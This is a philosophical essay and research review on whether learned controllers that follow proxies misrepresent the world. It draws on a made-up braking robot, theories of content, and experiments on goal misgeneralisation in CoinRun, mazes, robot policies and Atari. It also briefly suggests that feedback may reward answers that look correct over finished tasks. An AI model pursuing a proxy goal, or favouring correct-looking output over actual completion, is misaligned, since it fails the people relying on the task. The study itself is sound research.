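# Whether learned AI controllers that respond to proxies can misrepresent the world

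## What would it mean for a controller that follows a proxy to be wrong?

A controller is a system that maps inputs to actions. A learned controller gets this mapping from training, in which engineers supply examples or rewards and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system's numerical parameters until its actions score well. Policies that play video games, networks that steer robots and language models that operate software tools are all controllers. The engineers want the actions to depend on some condition, called the target, such as the presence of a coin to collect or a pedestrian to avoid. But if some other feature always accompanied the target during training, a controller that responds to that feature scores just as well. If the controller does respond to it, the feature is a proxy. In the CoinRun experiments, for instance, a game-playing agent trained on levels with a coin at the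 far end kept running to the end after the experimenters moved the coin.

People tend to describe such failures as mistakes, saying for example that the robot "thought" the traffic cone was a person. That may be literally true, or it may be a figure of speech, as when someone says that a thermostat next to a lamp believes the room is warm. Philosophers of mind use the terms vehicle and content to tell the two apart. A vehicle is an internal state that carries a meaning, such as a single unit in a network or a pattern of activity across many units. Its content is what it represents, and this determines the conditions under which the vehicle is correct. A system misrepresents the world when a vehicle occurs but its content is not true of the world. Nobody has a settled account of what gives a vehicle one content rather than another. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls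 this the content question and concedes that it has no agreed answer, although the cognitive sciences rely on content all the time.

### A robot that brakes for orange

Suppose a company trains the braking controller of a delivery robot on 10,000 camera frames. In 1,000 of them, a pedestrian in an orange vest stands in the robot's path. The other 9,000 show no pedestrian and nothing orange. After training, one internal unit fires exactly when something orange is ahead, and the robot brakes whenever that unit fires. The controller makes no errors on the training frames. On the street, however, the robot brakes for an orange traffic cone (a false alarm) and does not brake for a pedestrian in a grey coat (a miss).

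All of this describes only what the unit does. "Something orange is ahead" is the unit's trigger condition, which is whatever in fact makes the state occur. The trigger condition doesn't by itself settle the state's content, or what it means, and there are at least five candidates for that content.

| Candidate content of the unit's firing | Is the false alarm an error of content? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
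| "orange thing ahead" | No | The cone is an orange thing |
| "pedestrian ahead" | Yes | No pedestrian is there |
| "pedestrian or orange cone ahead" | No | The cone satisfies the second half |
| "brake now" | No | An instruction is neither true nor false, and the robot carried it out |
| none | No | There is no content to be false |

Only one candidate makes the false alarm a misrepresentation. Most readers would probably have chosen it by intuition, but Shea warns that intuitions about the content of simple internal states are weak evidence, and that a theory of content should be judged by how content helps explain behaviour.

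The disjunctive candidate looks like cheating, because one could keep adding items, such as an orange balloon or an orange tarpaulin, until the list covered everything that sets the unit off and the unit could never be false. Ruling out such lists on principle is harder than it looks, and philosophers call this the disjunction problem. "Brake now" is directive, meaning that it specifies something to bring about, whereas descriptive content specifies how things are. It therefore can't be false, though stopping for a cone may be a poor thing to command.

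The view that nothing in the controller is false deserves more respect than it usually gets. Shea borrows an example from the philosopher William Ramsey: in a rifle, the finger moves the trigger, the trigger moves the firing pin, and the pin sets off the cartridge. Someone could label the pin's movement "trigger pressed, fire a bullet", but the label would only restate the causal steps. The braking unit works in much the same way, with orange light as the input and braking as the output. If the comparison holds, the robot at the cone is dangerous in the way a rifle is when a sleeve catches the trigger, but nothing inside it is false.

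The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a living case. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Magnetic north is their proxy for low oxygen, so a bar magnet near the water can draw them upwards to their death. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who made the case famous, was looking for an example of misrepresentation in nature, but came to doubt that this was a clear one. Shea goes further and denies that the bacterium has any representational content, because its behaviour is fully explained by the field causing the alignment and the alignment causing the direction of travel.

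If the company's manual labels the unit a "pedestrian detector", then the unit makes an error, relative to the manual, when it fires at the cone. Dretske observes in *Experience as Representation* that thermometers represent temperature and speedometers represent speed because people use them that way, and that a change of use would change the meaning. The content that the manual gives the unit likewise comes from the engineers. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes this complaint about older AI programs, whose symbols for chess pieces or positions in a room represented something for the programmers and nothing for the machine. It is harder to say whether the unit would still have a content without the manual.

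The pedestrian in the grey coat is a different case because the unit did not fire, and misrepresentation requires a vehicle, meaning a state that carries content. If the unit's inactivity counts as a vehicle with the content "no pedestrian ahead", then it misrepresented the scene. If the inactivity is only the absence of a signal, the robot failed to represent the pedestrian but did not represent the path as clear. If the unit represents orange things, its inactivity was not an error on either reading, because nothing orange was there.

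### Four ways to go wrong

Someone who watches the robot stop abruptly in front of a cone will say that something has gone wrong. They could mean that the outcome was bad for the user, that a part malfunctioned, that the controller failed to generalise, or that one of its states had false content. These are easy to confuse, but in practice one can occur without another.

A bad outcome is bad relative to somebody's interests, as when the parcel arrives late. Truth and good outcomes often go together, but not always. Suppose the cone marks an open trench that the camera cannot see. Stopping saves the robot, but if the unit means "pedestrian ahead", its firing is still false. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in animals. Fleeing from something harmless is far less dangerous than failing to flee from a predator, so an animal may do best with a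 predator signal that errs systematically towards false alarms.

Malfunction concerns a part's function, meaning what it is for rather than what it happens to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer do so. Nothing in the robot is damaged in this way. The camera delivers a sharp image, and the unit computes its output from the pixels in the same way as it did on the last day of training.

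In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish dysfunction, where an artefact does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, where it may do its job but also produces unwanted effects. They argue that software cannot dysfunction, because what looks like dysfunction always traces back to a design error, and the program is correctly carrying out a design that nobody intended. They had hand-written programs in mind (their running example computes factorials), and no programmer designed the weights of a trained network line by line, so the argument applies to trained networks only by analogy. Still, the analogy fits the cone rather well. If the unit has a job that it is failing at, the evidence for that job will have to come from something other than a broken component.

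A controller fails to generalise when it does worse on new inputs than on those it trained on. We can establish this by comparing scores, without any view about meaning, but the scores alone don't show that the controller has misrepresented anything. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes two ways an incorrect representation may arise. Something may go wrong in the part of the system that produces it, or the inputs may shift while that part works as before, which philosophers call an uncooperative environment. Harding adds that theorists disagree about the second case, and that some of those who derive content from biological function would usually deny that an uncooperative environment produces misrepresentation at all. The cone is a shifted input, so calling the robot's stop a misrepresentation on the basis of test scores takes a side in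 that dispute.

All three failures can occur together without any false representation. For example, the robot might stop for the cone and then be stranded across the pavement because its brake jams. The outcome is bad, the brake has malfunctioned, and stopping for the cone shows that the controller generalised poorly. But if the unit means "orange thing ahead", its content was true throughout.

Consistency also does not show that a state is correct. The unit fires the same way at every cone, and an engineer might infer from this that it must be about orange things. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that a state can be wrong in the same way every time. For example, objects could lack the colours they appear to have, in which case colour experience would reliably misrepresent them. She offers this as an objection to theories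 that tie a state's content to what it tracks, so their defenders will resist it. But the possibility is enough to block an inference from consistency to correctness.

### The thin sense of "representation" and the explanatory one

Part of the confusion comes from the word "representation". In machine learning it is often a synonym for "intermediate activation", as Harding remarks, so any internal state of a network counts as one. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) defend this as useful engineering vocabulary because it lets researchers compare and manipulate internal states without first settling a philosophical debate. But they argue that problems arise when people draw conclusions about what a model represents from evidence that supports only the engineering use.

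The thin use of "represent" demands little. At the loosest of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish, any non-constant function of some data represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. In this sense, the braking unit represents orange things and also, across the training frames, pedestrians and vests. We don't have to choose among these, but the unit also can't misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The person reaches left for an object on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as they did without the glasses, so we can't identify the error by counting only information.

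The explanatory sense is more demanding because it has to account for what a system does, including its mistakes. Harding's example is BERT, an early language model, classifying the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. On this proposal, which may or may not be right, some internal state has a content that is false of the sentence, and that falsehood explains the verdict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) has a similar example, a network that treats two different inputs as the same and therefore outputs the wrong label. On that account, it is natural to describe the network as misrepresenting the inputs as the same, and the misrepresentation may help to explain the label.

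Harding gives three criteria for the explanatory sense. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding intends these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. The braking unit meets the information criterion for both orange things and pedestrians, because the two always appeared together in training, and its firing clearly drives the brake. Most of the disagreement is about the third criterion, misrepresentation.

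### Why a state that cannot be wrong may not represent at all

Many philosophers think that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia links especially to Paul Grice's 1957 work. The simplest argument for this view is that a state's content depends on when the state would be true and when it would be false. For example, a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on others. A state that is correct whatever happens can't be that belief, because it doesn't distinguish one way the world could be from another.

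Another argument starts from the difference between representing and indicating. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) point out in *What does it mean to represent?* that smoke indicates fire but does not represent it in any meaningful way. On Dretske's definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains, so nothing can indicate falsely. Smoke from a stage machine is not wrong about fire, because there is no fire for it to indicate. But a piece of rope can trigger the mental state "snake" in a person, who is then wrong about what is on the path. Whatever turns an indicator into a representation has to make this kind of error possible.

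Shea's reason is that psychologists use correct representations to explain success and incorrect ones to explain failure. A man who believes it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is will miss his train, and the size of his error predicts how late he reaches the platform. A notion of content that didn't allow for error could not explain failure in this way. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern for the study of the insides of neural networks. According to the dialogue, correlation with a physical process does not seem able to capture the capacity to get things wrong.

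A minority still disputes this view. *Conceptual Flux* (1994), a dissertation subtitled "The Case Against Mental Misrepresentation", starts from the common idea that use fixes meaning. If every use of a representation helps to fix what it means, no use can be a misuse. Most theorists respond by looking for a principled way to exclude some uses from fixing meaning, and the dissertation argues against these attempts.

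A representation must be capable of error, and it is unclear whether the most modest candidate for the braking unit's content, "orange thing ahead", meets this requirement. That content matches the condition that triggers the unit, so it can be false only when something goes wrong, as when a stain on the lens tints the whole street. This may be enough, since Harding requires only that error be possible in principle. But such errors don't explain the failures the company cares about, in which the robot stops for a cone. On this reading, the unit correctly represents the cone as orange, so the fault must lie in the link from orange to braking. If the content is instead "pedestrian ahead", the robot stops because the unit misrepresents the cone as a pedestrian. Anyone who prefers that reading, however, has to explain how the unit came to represent pedestrians when only orange has ever made it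 fire.

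## What have experiments found about controllers that follow proxies?

The delivery robot is made up, but researchers have trained many controllers that behave like it. They usually run a cue-conflict test, in which they train a controller where the proxy and the target occur together, then put it somewhere the two occur separately and observe which one its actions follow. A test of the delivery robot would show it a traffic cone and a pedestrian in a grey coat.

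In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward specified. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first explicit demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the agent can no longer act competently in the new setting. The agents were small networks playing simple games, and later researchers have moved on to robots that take written instructions. The early experiments are still a good place to start because the experimenters knew exactly which features had gone together in training.

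### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

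An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so to test whether their agents ignored it, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it somewhat less often than that. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with a different baseline, a policy that picks at random among rightward moves and jumps. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the baseline 55.50%. They suggest that the small gap may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Some of these researchers work for the company Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary fix, so they had a reason to make ordinary training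 look bad, but their result for the ordinary agent agrees with the earlier one.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. They trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the top right corner.

In both games the proxy was a place. A further maze experiment removed position as a clue by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, somewhere random in each training maze. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the route to the gem ran through the line). Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers intended, because the training rewards fit "get the yellow thing" and "get the line" equally well.

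In a later study, shape tended to influence agents' choices more strongly than colour did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. They then gave each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered, and recorded which object it reached first. The earlier study used different objects and different training, so the two results don't contradict each other, but nobody can predict which proxy an agent will follow from a rule as simple as "agents prefer colour to shape".

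The choices were still largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. They also found that when they trained an agent on one goal and then on another, features of the first goal still had some influence on its choices. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's response to that feature, and the agent learned much less about whatever was new. Someone who knew only the last stage of training could therefore guess the wrong proxy.

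In Langosco and colleagues' remaining game, Keys and Chests, collecting keys is a proxy that is useful up to a point. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displays as an inventory in a corner of the screen. Of the behaviours in these experiments, this one most resembles a mistake about the world, but it could equally be a response to key-shaped pixels that involves no view about keys.

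### Two proxies in one network

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method. The actor picks moves, and the critic estimates from the same screen how much reward will follow. During training, moves that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more likely, so the critic's errors can shape what the actor learns. The actor and the critic were separate sets of layers on top of one shared network that processed the image.

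To find out what the critic responded to, the experimenters compared its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The experimenters also mapped which pixels most affected the output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that these maps alone can't show that the coin had no influence.

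The actor seems not to have picked up the critic's proxy, even though it learned from the critic. The experimenters tested this by making the end wall permeable. An actor that shared the proxy would stop at the wall or come back after passing through it, but the agent carried on to the right every time it reached the wall (n = 114). In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent went through and then fell as it moved on.

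The critic's output was high roughly when the agent was next to the end wall, while a different condition triggered the actor's rightward movement. Training could not have revealed the difference, because running right always ended at the wall, beside the coin. This matters for claims about what "the agent" represented, because two parts of a single network used the same processed image, yet their responses diverged once running right no longer ended at the wall.

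### Does the agent have a goal at all?

The phrase "pursues the wrong goal" assumes that the agent is pursuing something. Langosco and colleagues tried to make this testable by borrowing a distinction between agents and devices from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. An agent, in this sense, acts as if to achieve some goal, while a device simply maps each observation to an action. The test takes the path that a controller follows and asks which description makes that path more probable:

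- P(path | agent) = the sum, over all candidate goals, of P(goal) × P(path | goal)
- P(path | device) = the sum, over all candidate devices, of P(device) × P(path | device)

A controller misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and, on average, the agent description fits its paths better.

The experiment used a grid of squares, where each candidate goal was to reach one particular square and each device responded only to the kind of square in front of it. The test distinguished competent pursuit of the wrong square from incompetence. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that headed efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route.

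The demonstration is modest because the researchers generated the paths from simple rules designed to imitate each kind of behaviour, so they were checking the definition, not classifying a trained network. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for goals, that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, and that systems of several agents don't fit the scheme. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the researchers define goal-directedness formally but never define what counts as low reward.

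The test is also limited as evidence about misrepresentation because it uses only the paths that systems take. Classifying a system as an "agent" means that a goal summarises its behaviour well. This doesn't identify any internal state that stands for the goal, and we can't tell from it whether an agent went to the wrong square because of a wrong goal or a false description of the scene.

### Robots that follow the camera instead of the instruction

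More recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers built on networks already trained on large amounts of text and images. They take in camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. The target is the task that the instruction names, so what the designers wanted is much clearer than in the maze.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three such controllers trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told each controller to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one laboratory's part of the collection and the Coke task from another's, and each part had its own look. The researchers infer that the controllers identified the task from the look of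 the scene, though they could not say which visual features the controllers used.

They then ran a more controlled experiment with a physical robot arm. They further trained π0, a widely used controller, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave the robot the second instruction from the first camera position, it tended to carry out the first instruction. Its success rate on such mismatched pairs was 0.2.

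Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran a similar crossed test on several controllers. They trained each one in simulation on two tasks that involved a bowl in different places, with each task filmed from a very different angle. They then swapped the angles and recorded where the gripper first closed. If it closed nearer to the wrong bowl location, they counted the controller as following the camera angle in that episode. They repeated the training from three random starting points, with 40 trials for each combination of task and angle.

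They also tested a remedy they call task scrubbing. During training, a small added classifier learns to predict the task from the controller's visual features, while the visual part of the network learns to prevent it from doing so. As a result, the visual signal of the task keeps changing, and the written instruction becomes the more stable guide.

| Controller | Followed the cue, ordinary training | Followed the cue, with scrubbing | Did the instructed task, ordinary training | Did the instructed task, with scrubbing |
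|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |

All figures are averages for crossed combinations. With ordinary training, π0 completed 70% of its tasks when the camera angle matched the instruction and none when it didn't, a clear case of proxy-following. SmolVLA learned from the same demonstrations and never followed the cue, so the data alone can't explain the problem. Gerigk and colleagues found that swapping the underlying vision-language network alone changed how readily a controller followed the cue. But SmolVLA did the instructed task in only 10% of crossed episodes, even though it never followed the cue, so a low score alone is poor evidence that a controller has learned a proxy.

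The remedy worked for π0.5 in two of the three training runs, but in the third the controller still followed the cue about 90% of the time. On a physical robot, the researchers trained a variant of SmolVLA to move a cup left or right, with the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicating the correct direction. It followed these cues in every crossed trial, but after scrubbing it followed the instruction in every one. They did only one training run per condition. The method also needs a label for each task, and they tried it only with pairs of tasks.

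### How common the problem is

Nobody has a figure for how often deployed controllers follow proxies. In most of these studies the experimenters built the correlation into the training data, so a rate of 99% shows what a controller will do when a proxy is available, not how often proxies are available. The spoon-and-Coke result is more worrying because the correlation was already in a dataset that many laboratories use.

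Experiments with Atari games provide another hint, because there too the proxies came with the standard training environment. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, and earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents use this paddle to work out where the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built altered versions of many Atari games, including a Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Most of their changes make a game easier for a person, such as stopping the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. They tested agents trained with a range of algorithms on about 30 alterations of 17 games, and every type of agent scored markedly lower overall on the altered games. They also tested 128 people on 15 games and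 report that the people adapted far better.

These results don't prove that each agent relied on a proxy in each game, because a drop in score does not identify a proxy, as the SmolVLA case showed. But they do suggest that an agent with an excellent score in its training environment has often learned something narrower than the game. Blüml and colleagues also warn that visual explanations can mislead. Maps of the pixels that matter to a Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to attend to the right things.

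For agents built on language models, the case so far rests more on argument than on experiment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests that human feedback during training may reward answers that look correct over actions that complete the task, and that even a small bias of this kind can affect many later steps in a long series of actions. This is plausible because answers that look correct usually are correct. But it is a proposed mechanism, not a cue-conflict result, and the robot figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

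### What varied training data does

The obvious remedy is to break the correlation between the proxy and the goal during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents became much better at going to the coin, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the CoinRun experiment, reports that agents trained with coins spread across only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

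*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few exceptions in training may not stop a controller from following a proxy. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the proxy and the target differ in a fraction α of training levels, a controller that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. If training stops once the controller is within a small margin ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with a controller that follows the proxy. If the delivery company had added ten frames of cones to its 10,000, for example, a controller that braked for all ten would still have been right 99.9% of the time.

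In three small maze games modelled on the earlier ones, agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until it was separated from the target in enough of the training levels. The threshold was about 10% of levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

Their alternative is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the current controller's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so the training procedure selects more of those levels. They prove that an idealised version of this method rules out goal misgeneralisation on every level it can choose. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all their regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels separated proxy from target, whereas ordinary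 training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which had access to the true best score for each level, stayed robust even when only one level in 100,000 did so. Versions that had to estimate the best score were less reliable, and one did worse than ordinary training in a version of Keys and Chests. These results also assume that the designers can produce levels that separate proxy from target and can reward the right behaviour on them.

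More variety is not always better, because it matters how the variety is arranged. Xing and colleagues analyse a dataset made of two equal parts that share no tasks and no camera views. Within each part, tasks and views are independent. They show that the association between task and view across the whole dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of views inside both parts, measured in bits. If each part has a single task and a single view, C is 0 and the association is perfect. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each of the four terms is 2 bits, C is 8 and the association falls to a third.

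The formula depends on tasks and views being independent within each part. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, MiniVLA's success on crossed combinations fell to zero. On the physical robot, they connected the two sets of demonstrations by adding a third object and filming it from both camera positions, so that camera position no longer determined the task. This raised the success rate on crossed combinations from 0.2 to 0.75.

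### Knowing the trigger without knowing the content

A good cue-conflict test can identify a trigger condition precisely. "Runs right" and "runs to the wall" both described the CoinRun agent fairly until the permeable wall separated them. But the method cannot separate two proposals about content that predict the same behaviour. Suppose a state inside a Pong agent rises and falls with the opponent's paddle, and the agent uses this state to position its own paddle. When the opponent stands still and the ball moves on, the agent misses the ball whether the state means "the opponent's paddle is high", which is true, or "the ball is high", which is false.

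Finding information about a proxy inside a network does not show that the controller acts on it. After task scrubbing, Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from the visual features with a simple classifier, so the information about the proxy was still there, even in controllers that no longer acted on the camera angle.

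## Can the information a state carries settle what it represents?

The simplest theory of content, which philosophers call the crude causal theory, holds that a mental state or a unit in a network represents horses if horses reliably cause the state or activate the unit. If this were true, an engineer could find out what a unit represents by recording what activates it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a now standard example to show why the theory fails as it stands. Suppose someone has a mental symbol for horses, and one dark night a cow in a field sets it off. We would naturally say that the person mistook a cow for a horse. But if a symbol represents whatever reliably causes it, this one means "horse or cow on a dark night". The symbol is then true of the animal in the field, so the theory implies that the person made no mistake.

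By the same reasoning, no other apparent error is an error either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a small fox that makes someone believe a cat is present. Because the fox causes the belief, it counts as one of the things that would make the belief true. The traffic cone raises the same disjunction problem for the braking unit. To avoid it, a causal theorist needs a reason to count only some of a state's causes as what the state represents. The reason can't be that the other causes produce errors, because the theory is supposed to explain what makes them errors.

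One possible reply is that the symbol represents whatever it correlates with best, and horses set it off far more often than cows do. Fodor answered that the symbol correlates even better with "horse or cow". This is right if "correlation" means the probability that a condition holds when the symbol occurs, because any horse is also a horse or a cow. But Roche and Sober point out in *Disjunction and Distality* that on the measure statisticians usually use, a symbol can correlate better with "horse" than with the disjunction. So it is worth calculating the correlations for a particular controller.

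### The braking unit in bits

Mutual information measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. The unit of measurement is the bit, which is what one learns from the toss of a fair coin. For a unit's state u (firing or silent) and a condition x (present or absent), the mutual information is

I = Σ Pr(u and x) × log₂ [ Pr(x given u) / Pr(x) ],

with one term for each combination of u and x that occurs.

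In the company's 10,000 training frames, the unit fires in the 1,000 frames that show a pedestrian and is silent in the other 9,000. Only two combinations occur, so the unit carries

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

about pedestrians. The total is less than one bit because pedestrians are fairly rare, and someone who always guessed "no pedestrian" would already be right 90% of the time. The sum for orange things is identical, term by term, because they appear in exactly the same frames. Mutual information therefore gives us no reason to prefer one label to the other.

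Now suppose the company adds 20 frames that show an orange cone and no pedestrian, and the unit still fires at everything orange. It then fires in 1,020 of 10,020 frames. For orange things, the sum still has two terms, 0.336 + 0.139 = 0.475 bits. For pedestrians, the frames in which the unit fires but no pedestrian is present add a negative third term, so the sum is 0.329 − 0.011 + 0.136 = 0.454 bits.

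| Candidate content | Bits, original frames | Bits, with 20 cone frames added |
|---|---|---|
| "orange thing ahead" | 0.469 | 0.475 |
| "pedestrian ahead" | 0.469 | 0.454 |
| "pedestrian or orange cone ahead" | 0.469 | 0.475 |

The correlation coefficient ranks the candidates in the same order. With the cones included, it is 1 for orange things and for the disjunction, and 0.989 for pedestrians.

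Orange, the trigger condition, was bound to score highest. How often a unit fires limits how much information any condition can share with it. A condition reaches that limit if it determines, in every frame, whether the unit fires. The trigger condition does this by definition, so no other candidate can beat it, though some may tie. It is also the only condition on which the unit makes no errors. Choosing the best-correlated candidate therefore means, in effect, choosing the description on which the unit makes the fewest errors, which leads to one on which it makes none.

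Mutual information doesn't even settle whether a state represents something as present or absent. A unit that fired only when nothing orange was ahead would carry as much information about orange things as one that fired only when something orange was ahead. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related point about explaining AI systems by their internal mechanisms. Researchers who find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system still don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

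### Probes measure information

In a real network, researchers usually don't know the trigger condition in advance, and the state they care about may be spread over thousands of units. So they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. Harding uses probes to give a testable version of the idea that a state carries information.

A probe gives each possible label a probability. Its loss on a frame, if we use base-2 logarithms, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, so a confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing. Now take the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and call it H. Some of that uncertainty may remain even for an ideal observer of the activations, and the mutual information is H minus what remains. No probe that sees only the activations can have an average loss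 below what remains. It follows that

mutual information ≥ H − average loss of the probe.

The probe's loss therefore gives a lower bound on the information the state carries. A low loss shows that the information is there, but a high loss may only mean that the probe was too simple to extract it. The inequality applies to the average loss over all the frames the probe could be given. Researchers estimate that average on frames held back from training, because a flexible probe can memorise its training frames.

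Suppose one researcher trains a probe on the unit with the label "pedestrian", and a colleague trains another with the label "orange thing". Both labels apply to the same original frames, so both researchers get the same classifier, with zero loss and 0.469 bits of information. The first reports that the unit encodes pedestrians, the second that it encodes orange, and the data support both reports equally.

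The 20 cone frames separate the probes only slightly. When the unit fires, the pedestrian probe does best by giving "pedestrian" a probability of 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. Its average loss is 0.014 bits, which gives 0.468 − 0.014 = 0.454 bits again, and it classifies 99.8% of frames correctly. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would probably still call the unit a pedestrian detector.

The result also depends on where the frames come from. A different street might yield 10,000 frames, of which 1,000 show a pedestrian. If 100 of those 1,000 show a pedestrian wearing orange, and 900 of the other 9,000 show an orange cone, the unit fires in 10% of the frames in each group. On this street it therefore carries no information about whether a pedestrian is present. If the unit's content simply followed the statistics, it would change when the robot moved to a street with different ones, even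 though the unit itself stayed the same. A theorist who wants to avoid this has to say which circumstances count, and early informational theories tried to do so.

### The learning period

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed, roughly, that only the circumstances in which a system learned count toward what its states represent. If a state perfectly indicates some condition during training, that condition is its content, and the state can be in error when something else sets it off later. This sounds promising for the robot, whose training included no cones.

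Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning stops. This is a serious problem for a child learning words, but less so for a controller whose engineers fix its parameters on a known date. Another objection is harder to answer. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who is trained to apply a mental symbol to dogs and sees a fox just after training ends. The fox triggers the symbol, and would have done so just before training ended too, so we could say the student had learned "dog or fox" all along. If the teacher replies that the lesson was about dogs, then the teacher's intentions are fixing the content. For the robot, that would again make the content depend on the label in the company's manual.

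Even if we consider only what actually happened in training, the braking unit perfectly indicated both pedestrians and orange things. Roche and Sober note that Dretske added a condition to deal with such cases. Roughly, a state's content is the most specific thing that it perfectly indicated. For the unit this is something like "pedestrian in an orange vest ahead", so its response to the cone is an error. But the condition is too strong. If the company filmed only in dry weather, the most specific content is "pedestrian in an orange vest in dry weather", and the unit would misrepresent a pedestrian in an orange vest whenever it rained. And once the training data include the 20 cones, the most specific content becomes "pedestrian in an orange vest or orange cone ahead", which is the kind of list that the theory was meant to rule out.

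One could instead relax the demand for perfect indication. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this creates a dilemma. Perfect correlation would pick out a content, but it is almost never found in real learning, where environments are noisy and learners make mistakes. Weaker correlations are realistic, but a state has them with many things. A state that guides a bird's pecking may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks, all of which correlate with being fed. If we accept correlations of 98%, the braking unit can mean "pedestrian ahead" despite the 20 cones, but it can also mean "orange thing ahead".

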